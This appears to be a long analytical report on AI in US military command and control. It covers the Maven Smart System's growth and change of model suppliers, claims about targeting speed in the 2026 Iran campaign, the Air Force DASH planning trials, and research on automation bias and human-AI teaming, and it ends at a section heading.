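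By September, Michael was telling reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports him saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In October, Sankar said the change had had no operational impact. He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron, but his list was for the whole department, not just Maven.

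Both men have reasons to describe the change as painless, since Michael's department ordered it and Sankar's company supplies the software. Michael's comparison is also hearsay about what users prefer, not a test of accuracy. According to Stan, Sankar said that people who build AI applications choose their own models, so two headquarters could run similar tasks on different models and get different answers. A function that worked well with Claude needs new tests with Grok, which may interpret the same patrol report differently.

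### From experiment to permanent programme

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Palantir had said in 2024 that Project Maven became a program of record at NGA in 2023, but Feinberg's order concerned the command software.

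It also moved administration and oversight of the software from NGA to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Stanley heads. In the memo, which DefenseScoop obtained, Feinberg called AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of the strategy for CJADC2, the effort to link all the services' sensors and weapons. He asked Michael to consider whether Maven should eventually belong to a dedicated CJADC2 office.

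Probasco, the CSET researcher, told DefenseScoop that Maven did not strictly need the new status. She saw it mainly as a signal to the services to organise training and maintenance. She thinks Maven grew so fast because it had so little structure, and she wonders whether formal management will stifle it. The former official who spoke about command and control worried that the Pentagon could be locked in for a decade if Palantir makes Maven the platform on which all the others depend. In DefenseScoop's report on the transition, a former senior official suspected that the rush had left security flaws, but gave no examples.

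Spending on Maven has grown quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, initially to serve five of its major commands. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. CSIS reports that the 2027 budget request includes a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a second battle management platform.

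Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, told a conference that the number had passed 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked the latest increase to the war in Iran, but the number had grown at a similar pace before the war, rising about two and a half times in the eight months to January. If users had doubled every six months from May 2025, as Palantir claims they do, Maven would have had about 50,000 in January and 127,000 in September, fairly close to the reported totals. These totals don't separate people who work on targeting from those who file reports or track supplies.

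On 1 October a Marine Corps licence took effect that lets all its commands, including the reserves, open Maven accounts on any network they are allowed to use. Until then, Terrill writes, only certain units had access, and only on a secret-level network. About 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before a training meeting in August. In 2025 NATO bought its own version, MSS NATO, for the command that runs the alliance's operations.

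Computing power may limit further growth. Mazol said the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. It has asked Congress to fund a programme called AI Arsenal, in which contractors would run government-owned data centres. It also wants computers in containers close to the fighting.

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Existing programmes would continue without interruption, according to the announcement carried in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Eleven days later, Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that experts were urging the Pentagon to share more information about the office with the public, as the CDAO had done.

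## How much faster do headquarters work with AI?

A headquarters can be faster by spending less time on each target, handling more targets in a day, or doing the same work with fewer people. People who quote figures for the Maven Smart System often do not distinguish between these, and the best-known figure is about the number of people.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with its suppliers. Developers changed the software and soldiers tested it in cycles of about 90 days. The tests covered the process from finding possible targets to firing at them, starting with simulations and working up to live rounds against practice targets. The first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

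*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the Corps later matched the performance of the cell that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in American military history. It had more than 2,000 staff, while the Corps used about 20. If the two cells performed equally well, the software saved a great deal of labour, but the comparison does not show whether it saved time.

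Probasco's team, which included researchers from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched an exercise in June 2023. The Corps supplied the data from Maven, so the test was not fully independent. The paper is mainly about how the Corps got the software built, and Probasco leaves out operational details because the system is in use. She does not say whether "performance" means targets per day, minutes per target or accuracy, or which factors the comparison held constant. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the comparison to 2022, while CSIS dates it to the exercises of 2023–24.

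The 2,000 may also include people who had little to do with urgent targets. Probasco gives no source for the number, but it is close to the size of the entire air operations centre. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary from the end of the campaign, puts the centre's staff at 1,966. They ran more than 41,000 flights in 30 days, including refuelling, airlift and leaflet drops. Of these, 156 were missions against "time-sensitive" targets (leaders, terrorists and suspected weapons of mass destruction) and 686 were against other dynamic targets, which together make about 28 a day. If the 2,000 is the staff of the whole centre, as the similar numbers suggest, many of those people did work that the Corps's 20 did not have to do.

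An exercise is also easier than a war, because the organisers choose the practice targets and a mistake kills nobody. Satellites, networks and weapons also improved in the twenty years between the two cells, so even a careful count could not isolate the effect of AI. To isolate it, researchers would have to give similar staffs the same targets, with and without the software, and measure both errors and time. The Air Force's DASH trials made this kind of comparison for one task, drawing up battle plans.

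A figure from a real deployment is more modest. Corps officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in support of a contingency operation. That is about twice the 28 missions a day in 2003, although "processed" may include targets that nobody attacked. According to GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the officials thought more advanced AI could raise that to 5,000 a day. Army leaders also hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions not to attack. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

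### A thousand targets in a day

The American air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command published running totals of the targets struck, starting with about 6,000 for the first 13 days in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The earlier counts come from briefings reported in IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* and by Israel National News. The last column below is calculated from the totals, which are all rounded.

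| Period | Targets struck | Reported by | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | IANS | 1,000 |
| First 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | Israel National News | About 300 |
| First 13 days | About 6,000 | CENTCOM | About 450 |
| First 29 days | More than 11,000 | CENTCOM | About 310 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | CENTCOM | About 220 |

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said they had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. But General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the first day as the result of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against these targets. Much of the work of finding and identifying targets and matching weapons to them had therefore been done before the war began. Maven may have helped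 with that preparation too, but we cannot tell how long it took from the number of strikes on the first day.

The White House's breakdown of the 13,000 includes about 1,450 industrial targets. Factories do not move, so staff could prepare many of those attacks well in advance. The lower rate after the first day also fits a campaign that opened with a prepared list, but a shortage of aircraft, weapons or worthwhile targets would have had the same effect.

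Targets that appeared during the campaign are a better test. Caine said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, LatestLY reported. That is about 105 a day, nearly four times the 28 missions a day in 2003. However, the two figures probably measure different things. The Air Force put most of its 2003 strikes in another category, for aircraft that supported ground troops or hunted for targets inside an assigned area. These aircraft hit 15,592 aim points, many of which might count as dynamic targets today.

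Coalition aircraft struck 19,898 aim points in 30 days in Iraq in 2003, or about 660 a day, without Maven. The average in Iran was about 340 targets a day, but one target can contain several aim points. The coalition also had more than 700 fighter aircraft in 2003, compared with about 200 early in the Iran campaign, and had a large ground force to support. These differences affect the daily count regardless of how fast headquarters work. Preparation doesn't distinguish the two wars, since Air Force Magazine (2003) describes months of work on target dossiers before the invasion.

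### "Tenfold" and "fivefold"

CSIS says, without giving a source, that the 1,000 targets of the first day were a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. This implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, which is believable for an ordinary day of planned attacks, since the 2003 average was about 140 aim points a day, excluding strikes in support of ground forces. But it is misleading to compare an ordinary day in one war with the opening day of another.

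Central Command told GAO's auditors that tools from the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of Pentagon trials held about every three months, let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. GAO does not give the underlying numbers. Central Command also credited better sharing and processing of data, and AI may be only part of that improvement.

The "fivefold" claim comes from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Katrina Manson quotes in *Project Maven*. According to CSIS's account of the book, the official said language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. It isn't clear whether the two gains should be multiplied or added. A ten-hour job would take 12 minutes if they multiply to fifty, and 40 minutes if they add up to fifteen. The official's agency produced Maven's vision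 models, so it had an interest in their success.

None of these claims comes with a published baseline, a list of the steps that were timed or an error rate. Even if they are all honest estimates, they may be of little use for working out how much sooner a commander can attack a target.

### Why a faster step shortens the cycle by less

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI can cut processes that took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. That may well be true of some steps, but the headquarters still has to wait for the others.

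The air tasking cycle takes 72 hours. The first 12 are spent on the commander's guidance. Target development begins 60 hours before the flying day, and the written order goes out 12 hours before it, leaving the flying units 12 hours to prepare. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say AI could speed up steps that take 60 hours. That figure is the sum of the individual stages, but two of them overlap by 12 hours, so the steps take only 48 hours from start to finish.

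Suppose software makes everything in those 48 hours ten times faster:

*12 hours of guidance + (48 ÷ 10) hours of planning + 12 hours of preparation = 28.8 hours*

The whole cycle is then 2.5 times faster (72 ÷ 28.8). The part that nobody speeds up limits the overall gain, an effect computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

| Speed of the planning part | Planning time | Whole cycle | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
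| As now | 48 hours | 72 hours | None |
| 2 times faster | 24 hours | 48 hours | 1.5 times |
| 10 times faster | 4.8 hours | 28.8 hours | 2.5 times |
| 100 times faster | 29 minutes | 24.5 hours | 2.9 times |
| Instant | 0 | 24 hours | 3 times |

Going from ten times faster to a hundred saves only a little over four hours. The cycle would fall below 24 hours only if commanders issued their guidance sooner or the units prepared more quickly. The gain also depends on where the cycle is measured from. The Air Force's manual starts it 108 hours before the flying day, because it includes earlier work on strategy. Measured from that point, the same tenfold improvement shortens the cycle to 64.8 hours, which makes it 1.7 times as fast.

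A tenfold gain across all the planning is optimistic. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI can reliably match weapons to targets and plan the details of each mission, and they would leave that work to experienced people. They expect the largest savings in building the target list, allocating aircraft to missions and writing the order. They say the Corps built target lists significantly faster with Maven and expect the same for air attacks, but they give no figure. Allocating aircraft resembles the scheduling that parcel companies already automate. Allocation now takes 12 to 18 hours, an estimate that relies on a dissertation from 2005, and might take a few hours with human review. Writing the order takes about six hours and could become little more than a final check. If allocation fell from 15 hours to three and writing the order from six hours to one, with nothing else changed, the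 cycle would take 55 hours, only 1.3 times as fast as now. A faster target list could add to that gain, but the complete system they describe does not yet exist.

A shorter cycle would let the headquarters base each order on newer information, but it would not by itself produce more strikes, because the headquarters would still issue one order a day. Staff lock the target list 36 hours before the flying day. Faster replanning could also let a commander add an urgent target after that, even if the cycle still took 72 hours.

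Faster software can also create a backlog at the next step. If it puts forward ten times as many targets and the number of legal advisers stays the same, targets will wait for review or each will get a tenth of the attention. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that leaders who see some steps speed up will allow too little time, and too few people, for the judgements that remain. A staff could instead spend the saved hours checking the plan and comparing alternatives, which might produce better plans but would not make the staff faster.

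### Spreadsheets, networks and ammunition

At almost every command that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco visited or contacted, somebody joked that Microsoft Office was the main weapon system. Staff build the target list in Excel and PowerPoint, and security rules or poor connections often force different headquarters to edit separate copies. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list and another keeps working from an older copy, aircraft may attack the building. A shared database could prevent this, even without AI.

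Scheduling software needs data that headquarters often lack. Suppose a target requires four long-range missiles, and a squadron has two pilots and two aircraft that can carry two missiles each. The software cannot check whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile unless somebody has entered their qualifications. The squadron has a record of these but may treat it as local paperwork, so an officer has to phone and ask. Some units also hesitate to share their data because others might misread it or find mistakes. The Pentagon called for common data standards in its 2006 defence review. Since then it has made good progress on sharing intelligence and the positions of its forces, but little on sharing data about ammunition stocks, spare parts and crew qualifications.

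GAO found similar obstacles across the CJADC2 effort. The services had bought systems to their own specifications, often with proprietary connections that other software could not use. Under security rules, officials also could not put Australia and Japan, for example, on the same network if each had an agreement to share data with the United States but not with the other. Service and command officials blamed some of the longest delays on moving data between classification levels, a problem that the team in charge of CJADC2 said was beyond its authority.

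The auditors also described a success at Central Command, where planners used to collect supply information separately and combine it with their plans in documents and slides. After the Pentagon's AI office connected two large data systems, the planners could see supply problems while still working on a plan. But the organisations running such experiments did not share their lessons widely, so others risked solving the same problems again. GAO made three recommendations in April 2025. The Pentagon accepted two and partly accepted the other, which was to set up a framework for guiding investment and tracking progress.

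A later audit by the Pentagon's inspector general, *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (July 2025), covered only information sharing with partners, one of the five parts of the CJADC2 plan. No public audit appears to have timed a headquarters with and without AI.

The Army is running its own trials of a new system, Next Generation Command and Control. In the Ivy Sting exercises in Colorado, the 4th Infantry Division trained AI models to review sensor data and propose targets, and the commander decided whether to fire. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, writes that the aim is for humans to make decisions "at machine speed" but gives no timings. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI projects, said that computing power and storage were almost unlimited at the strategic level, but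 that a foxhole was "an entirely different story". Software that works quickly in a large headquarters may therefore be slower, or not work at all, near the front.

A headquarters with good data and fast computers can still run out of ammunition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units using Maven will quickly run out unless resupply speeds up too. In 2003, coalition aircraft used about three bombs or missiles for every two aim points. At that rate, attacking the 5,000 targets a day that the Corps hopes for would take 7,500 weapons a day, even if each target had only one aim point. In four days, the Corps would use more weapons than the aircraft did in the whole 30-day campaign.

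## Are machine-made battle plans as good as those of human staffs?

In a US Air Force trial in September 2025, judges accepted 97 per cent of the plans from the best software and 48 per cent of those from human crews. However, the crews worked under time pressure on problems outside their normal training, and the Air Force has published little about how the judges assessed the plans. Somebody also has to check the software's plans, and checking can take longer than drawing up plans by hand.

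### From an order to a plan

A course of action (COA) is one of several worked-out plans that a staff puts to its commander. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose software that could produce COAs by following the steps that staffs already use, but they do not test a finished system. Two of the three work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency.

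First, a language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the tasks, the purpose and the limits. In one of the paper's examples, a battalion has to secure a hill and a road. Park and colleagues say this step needs the most precision, because a misread mission leads to flawed plans.

Next, the software pairs forces with tasks. It can discard any pairing that breaks a hard limit, such as an aircraft without the fuel to reach a target, and then compare the rest. Suppose a fighter and an armed drone have to attack a missile launcher and a radar, with these invented chances of success:

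| | Launcher | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 90% | 80% |
| Armed drone | 70% | 10% |

The fighter is the better choice for either target. But if the software sends it to the launcher, the drone has to attack the radar and will probably fail. On average, that plan destroys 1.0 targets (0.9 + 0.1). Sending the fighter to the radar and the drone to the launcher destroys 1.5 (0.7 + 0.8), so the software has to compare whole plans instead of choosing the best weapon for each target in turn. Ten aircraft can be paired with ten targets in more than 3.6 million ways, though optimisation algorithms can find the best plan without trying them all. Supporting forces make the problem harder, since two bombers may need the same tanker at the same time.

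The best plan also depends on the value the staff assign to each target in the software. If they count the launcher as five times as important as the radar, sending the fighter to the launcher scores higher, 4.6 points to 4.3.

Park and colleagues think that current AI can generate every possible course of action if it has the right data. In practice, this can only mean every combination of the choices its designers have listed, so a plan to deceive the enemy will not appear unless deception is one of those choices.

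The software then simulates each plan against the enemy's most likely plan. A plan that succeeds in 700 of 1,000 runs, each with different luck, scores 70 per cent. Today's simulations follow fixed rules, which Park and colleagues consider too simple. They propose an AI model trained on doctrine, past combat and plans that officers have judged to be good. Finally, the software compares the plans on their chance of success, expected losses and reliability, recommends one and explains why.

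Where sensors have not found an enemy unit, the simulation uses a generative model to estimate its position from the terrain and the enemy's doctrine. For example, the model might place artillery behind a hill. The map shows these estimated units in dashed lines. If the enemy commander has put the guns somewhere else, the 70 per cent figure is based on the wrong positions.

A language model can also draft the plan itself. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, which takes military doctrine and a mission in text or images and returns courses of action within seconds. Such a draft can read well even if the aircraft lack the fuel to carry it out, so it still needs the calculations described above.

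### The DASH trials of 2025

The Air Force has compared planning software with people in a series of two-week trials called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The trials draw on an Air Force scheme that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025). Each trial in 2025 tested one of those 13 decisions.

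Air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, first worked through a scenario with their usual tools while programmers watched. The programmers then wrote software to help the battle managers, who advised them on it. The squadron that hosts the trials also analyses the results, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025).

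| | DASH-1 (April) | DASH-2 (July) | DASH-3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can and may we do about this object? | Which weapon suits this target best? | What full plan, with supporting forces, would work? |
| Crews | American and Canadian | American | American, Canadian and British |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| People alone | Time not published | Three plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
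| Software | Team with software seven times faster | Ten plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Quality | Errors "on par" with people's | Errors similar to people's; one tool about 70% valid | People 48% valid; best tool 97% |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that the software in DASH-1 produced three times as many valid answers as people did without it. If the software and the people had the same error rate, the software also produced about three times as many wrong answers. Crews worked seven times as fast with the software, but they used it in their second scenario, after practising on a similar one, so practice may explain part of the gain.

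The DASH-2 times come from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the trials. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) uses them to calculate a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. But in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the team's director, Colonel John Ohlund, said the software was 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. The two officers may have been describing different tools or different parts of the job. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, which is far more than a commander could compare.

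Some of these plans would not have worked. The general's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a cloudy day. A person would have thought of the weather without being told. The general thought two weeks had been too short to build in proper checks. The host squadron's commander told DefenseScoop that errors of this kind also arose because the Air Force had not supplied the weather data.

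### What "up to" and "best" leave out

The DASH-3 figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which quotes Ohlund as saying that the software was "up to 90% faster". That 90 per cent is the largest gain, not the typical one. It is also hard to reconcile with the other figures, because cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent leaves almost two minutes, not less than one.

The 97 per cent figure is the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of plans that the judges examined. Reporting only the best score exaggerates how good the software is. If all seven tools were equally good, with 90 per cent of their plans valid, and judges examined 30 plans from each, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one tool would score 29 (97 per cent) or 30 by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 48 and 97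 per cent, but a typical tool may have done noticeably worse than the best one.

The human score probably understates what an experienced staff can do. Ohlund says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training. One problem involved protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The participants included an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had an hour to solve the problems, with about 20 pages of new material to absorb and unclassified stand-ins for their normal data.

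The software makers had the same 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its program could process them. A headquarters at war might not have time to do this. But staffs do face unfamiliar problems in war, and Ohlund said the crews often forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the best software retained all of it. That is an advantage even if a rested and experienced staff would have scored well above 48 per cent.

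The Air Force judged the plans itself. The published accounts do not define "viable" or "tactically valid", or state whether the judges knew which plans came from software. They also give no validity score for plans that people finished with the software's help, although the Air Force intends to use the software this way. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*, 2026) that human-machine teams will outperform any person or machine working alone. The DASH-3 figures do not show whether she is right, because they compare people alone with software alone.

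Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. His team reported no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output) in DASH-3. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand. Some of the DASH-2 plans had failed to take weather into account.

### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three decisions from the earlier trials, using tools from different companies. One tool proposed what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapons and a third added the supporting forces. Linking tools compounds their errors. If each step is right 90 per cent of the time and a mistake at any step spoils the plan, about 73 per cent of plans are sound.

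Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they could finish five or six in that time (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way but that the first results resembled those of earlier trials (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

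Another DASH trial followed in July, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or validity figures for it. The trial used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does, and Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. A single validity score will be harder to produce for such problems.

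### Checking ten plans

Even a small error rate adds up when software offers many plans. If each of ten plans has a 97 per cent chance of being valid and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is bad is:

*1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26 per cent*

If 70 per cent of plans are valid and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten plans is invalid is 97 per cent. But plans from one program often share their errors. In DASH-2, a single correction would have raised one tool's validity from about 70 per cent to more than 90, so at least two-thirds of its invalid plans had the same cause. The table compares independent errors with the opposite extreme, in which a single cause makes either all ten plans invalid or none.

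| Chance that each plan is valid | Errors | At least one of ten is bad | All ten are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Independent | 26% | Practically never |
| 97% | One shared cause | 3% | 3% |
| 70% | Independent | 97% | About 6 in a million |
| 70% | One shared cause | 30% | 30% |

If the ten plans have independent errors, some of them are almost certainly good, but the commander has to find out which. Comparing the plans does not reveal an error with a shared cause, because all ten ignore the clouds, so their agreement can be falsely reassuring.

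The DASH-2 crews needed 16 minutes to draw up three plans themselves. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking ten machine-made plans would take them 50 minutes, about three times as long. To finish in 16 minutes, they would have to check each plan in about a minute and a half. The errors were also subtle, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias).

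This comparison is somewhat unfair to the software, because human plans need checking too. If each human plan has a 48 per cent chance of being valid, as in DASH-3, and errors are independent, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of three is invalid. A staff that needs only one plan can also stop checking at the first valid one. If 70 per cent of plans are valid and errors are again independent, it would check 1.4 plans on average, which takes about seven minutes. The saving is still useful but far less than 400-fold, and the staff gives up most of the benefit of having ten alternatives.

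Sochia's account supports this. Five or six tasks an hour is roughly ten minutes each, although DASH tools generate plans in seconds. People presumably spent most of that time reading, checking and choosing plans.

Software can do some of the checking. It can test thousands of plans in moments against limits on fuel, range, missile stocks and arrival times, and reject any that break one. Suppose 70 per cent of the plans are valid and the software catches four in five of the invalid ones without rejecting any valid ones. About 92 per cent of the remaining plans are then valid. The staff can concentrate on questions that need judgement.

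A rule against using infrared-guided weapons in cloud is easy to write, but it can't be applied if the weather data are missing. If a plan's checker and planner use the same incomplete database, both will miss the same error. A separate team working from separate data would make a better checker, but would take more time and money. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle management programmes, told a conference that keeping each use of AI narrow lets people keep a fairly good sense of what the results should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

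### A valid plan can still fail

A plan can respect every limit on fuel and range and still be exactly what the enemy expects. Suppose a strike can approach from the north or the south, and the enemy can defend only one side. These are its invented chances of success:

| | Enemy defends north | Enemy defends south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack from north | 40% | 90% |
| Attack from south | 70% | 30% |

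Software that treats the enemy as equally likely to defend either side will recommend the north every time, because the average chance of success is higher there. An enemy that notices this will defend the north and cut the chance of success to 40 per cent. If the attacker instead chooses at random, going north four times in nine, the chance is about 57 per cent whichever side the enemy defends. Both routes are valid plans, so a validity score would not show whether the attacker is predictable.

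Real enemies also have options that do not appear in such a table. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis office, said in November 2026 that the fog of war, the uncertainty of battle, "is not something we really know how to incorporate" into wargames. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026), he suggests that AI personas of commanders and operators might help, but warns that adversaries may think differently from Americans. If they do, a persona trained on American habits would predict their decisions poorly.

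The commander's purpose is also difficult to score. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models in military decisions, warns that software rewarded only for enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the errors of past wars of attrition. Suppose Park and colleagues' battalion has to secure the hill and the road so that the forces following it can advance. One plan is to blow up the road's only bridge to keep enemy reserves away. This plan could score highest in a simulation that counts only who holds the ground, even though the following forces could no longer use the road.

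## What happens to human judgement when a machine recommends?

In human-machine teaming, people and software each do part of a task and can correct each other. The argument for it is that software can search more images and reports than any staff could read, while people understand the context and take responsibility for the decision. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) counts ethical judgement, adaptability and creativity among human strengths, and data processing and pattern recognition among the machine's. *Trust in AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, adds that armed forces still use too many people for tasks that technology does better and faster.

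Human review of a machine's recommendations improves decisions only if the reviewer can tell good ones from bad. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, 900 valid and 100 invalid, and a reviewer approves or rejects each one. The reviewers in this table are invented.

| Reviewer | Bad targets rejected | Valid targets rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
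| Catches half the errors, rejects 5% of valid targets | 50 | 45 | 905 |
| Catches half the errors, rejects 10% of valid targets | 50 | 90 | 860 |
| Catches 90% of the errors, rejects 5% of valid targets | 90 | 45 | 945 |

Because the software is usually right, even a slightly overcautious reviewer makes more wrong decisions than someone who approves everything. But the reviewer in the third row halves attacks on wrong targets. That review is worthwhile if attacking one wrong target is at least 1.8 times as bad as missing a valid one (90 ÷ 50), and most people would say it is far worse than that.

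### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. An officer makes an error of commission by approving a timber lorry as a target because the software labelled it a launcher, and an error of omission by overlooking a real launcher because the software drew no box around it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. An error in an automated aid set off a series of human and machine failures, which the established practice of relying on the automatic settings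 made worse. The crews' psychology alone therefore does not explain the accidents, because people may follow a machine when procedures require it, whatever they privately think of it.

People can also reject good advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement.

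Calibrated trust lies between these two failures and means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. It is hard to achieve, partly because good performance makes people less watchful. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite reported more automation-bias errors when the software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* argues that reliability is a reasonable basis for trust when AI classifies objects or summarises information, but a weaker one when it generates plans or predicts what an enemy will do. Analysts can count how often a detector was right about tanks, but they cannot check the result of a plan that nobody carried out.

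The options on the screen also affect judgement. People tend to start from what they see and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In the Maven example, the screen listed four ways to attack the launcher, and an officer comparing them may never ask whether to wait. Wood and colleagues warn that such systems may worsen action bias, the preference for acting over doing nothing.

Over time, people may lose the skills they need to check the software. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a fear of "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave difficult choices to machines gradually get worse at making them. They also discuss moral buffering, in which people follow the machine because it lets them share the blame. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments described below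 were too short to test for a loss of skill.

### Are people with machines better than either alone?

Civilian experiments give little support to the Air Force psychologist Elizabeth Frost's view that human-machine teams beat either partner working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

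People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 on Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone. The loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as an officer does when approving or rejecting a target. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed an average gain of 0.19, though this could be due to chance.

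It mattered a great deal who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments illustrates both results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

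Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. For example, people who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

As military software improves, the people checking it may start to lower its average accuracy. The best tool in the DASH-3 trial was so far ahead of the crews that the two together might well have performed worse than the tool alone. However, average accuracy counts every mistake equally. A reviewer who catches the one plan that would hit a hospital is worth having, even if they also reject enough good plans to lower the average.

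The pattern has persisted with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which overlapped with the earlier studies. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less data. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the team checked only small samples of their work.

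### Experiments with military tasks

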